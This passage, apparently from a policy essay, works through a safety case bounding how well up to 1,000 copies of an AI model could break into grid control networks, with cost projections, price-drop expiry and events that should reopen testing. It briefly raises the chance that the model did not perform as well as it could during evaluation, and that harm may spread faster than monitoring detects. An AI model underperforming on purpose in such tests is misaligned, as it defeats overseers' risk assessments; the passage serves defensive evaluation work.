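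Later teams improved the scores of the laboratory's earlier models by at most ten percentage points, so it uses ten points as its margin. Adding this to the top of the range gives 35%, which is below the threshold. As a check, it runs 1,000 copies on 50 of the networks, chosen at random, for $4.2 million. They solve seven, or 14%, which is consistent with the projection. The laboratory can now make a specific claim:

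> For the next six months, up to 1,000 copies of this model version will solve fewer than 40% of networks like those in our test, if nobody improves on our best design by more than ten percentage points. This applies to a single 12-hour run with the listed tools and token budget. Such a group is therefore unlikely to be able to break into a grid operator's control network.

The claim still depends on the experts' judgement about the threshold, on the curves, and on the model having performed as well as it could. It also covers only a fairly small attack. At $7 per copy-hour, running 1,000 copies for 12 hours costs $84,000. An attacker with $1 million could run almost 12,000 copies for the same time, or make 11 attempts with 1,000 copies each.

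The results do not support the same claim for 10,000 copies. The S-shaped curve predicts that they would solve about 27% of the networks, but the upper end of its interval is 54% without the check run and about 47% with it. Both exceed the threshold even before adding the margin. The laboratory would need larger runs, a different argument or reliable limits on how many copies anyone can use.

Even the claim about 1,000 copies could soon fail if computing gets cheaper. If the laboratory relies only on its three original runs, the top of the range plus the margin reaches 40% at about 1,600 copies. An attacker with $84,000 could afford that many if the price fell from $7 to about $4.40 per copy-hour. If prices fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, this would take just over two months, though the price of one particular model may fall more slowly. A half-price service like OpenAI's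 could make 1,600 copies affordable immediately if it were fast enough for the attack. The laboratory should therefore also state its claim in terms of money and let it expire when the price reaches $4.40, even if the six months are not over.

### What should reopen the case?

The laboratory should decide in advance which events would make it test again. The Code already treats changes in a model's tools, computing or use as possible grounds for an update, along with serious incidents involving similar models. For a case about groups of copies, four kinds of event matter most:

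| Event | Sign to watch for | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new orchestration method | Another team reports a clear gain on difficult tasks | Try the method with 100 copies |
| A fall in price | The original budget buys about 1,600 copies | Recalculate the range for the larger group |
| A model that coordinates better | An update improves group results | Repeat the runs with 1, 10 and 100 copies |
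| A surprising large run | A similar model does much better in a large group than its small runs predicted | Check the projection with more runs of 1,000 copies |

The laboratory can screen new orchestration methods fairly cheaply by running 100 copies on 100 of the networks. This costs $840,000 ($84,000 × 10), compared with $3.4 million for the full set. On the S-shaped curve, a method that raises the score of 1,000 copies by the ten-point margin, from 13% to 23%, raises the score of 100 copies only from about 6% to 11%. The laboratory should therefore reopen the case if the method solves 11 or more of the 100 networks. If the networks are equally hard, a method no better than the old one would do this by luck about one time in 25.

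Under the Code, a developer can reduce some of its testing for a new model that scores no higher than an older, safe one on relevant lightweight benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater risk. Those benchmarks should include at least one group task. Training in teamwork can improve a group's results without changing a single copy's score, so a developer that runs only single-agent tests could miss the improvement.

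Large runs by other companies also matter, even if their purpose is harmless. If a thousand copies of a similar model succeed at a task on which a hundred made no progress, the laboratory should question its own curve. It should give near misses the same attention, because if copies in an incident reached the last step of an attack before someone stopped them, their failure is poor evidence that they lacked the ability.

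Reopening a safety case helps only if the developer can still act on the result. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm may spread faster than monitoring can detect it, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least reduce the number of copies each customer may run while it repeats the tests. A developer cannot take back published weights, so the original case needs a safety margin large enough to cover years of cheaper computing and better orchestration.
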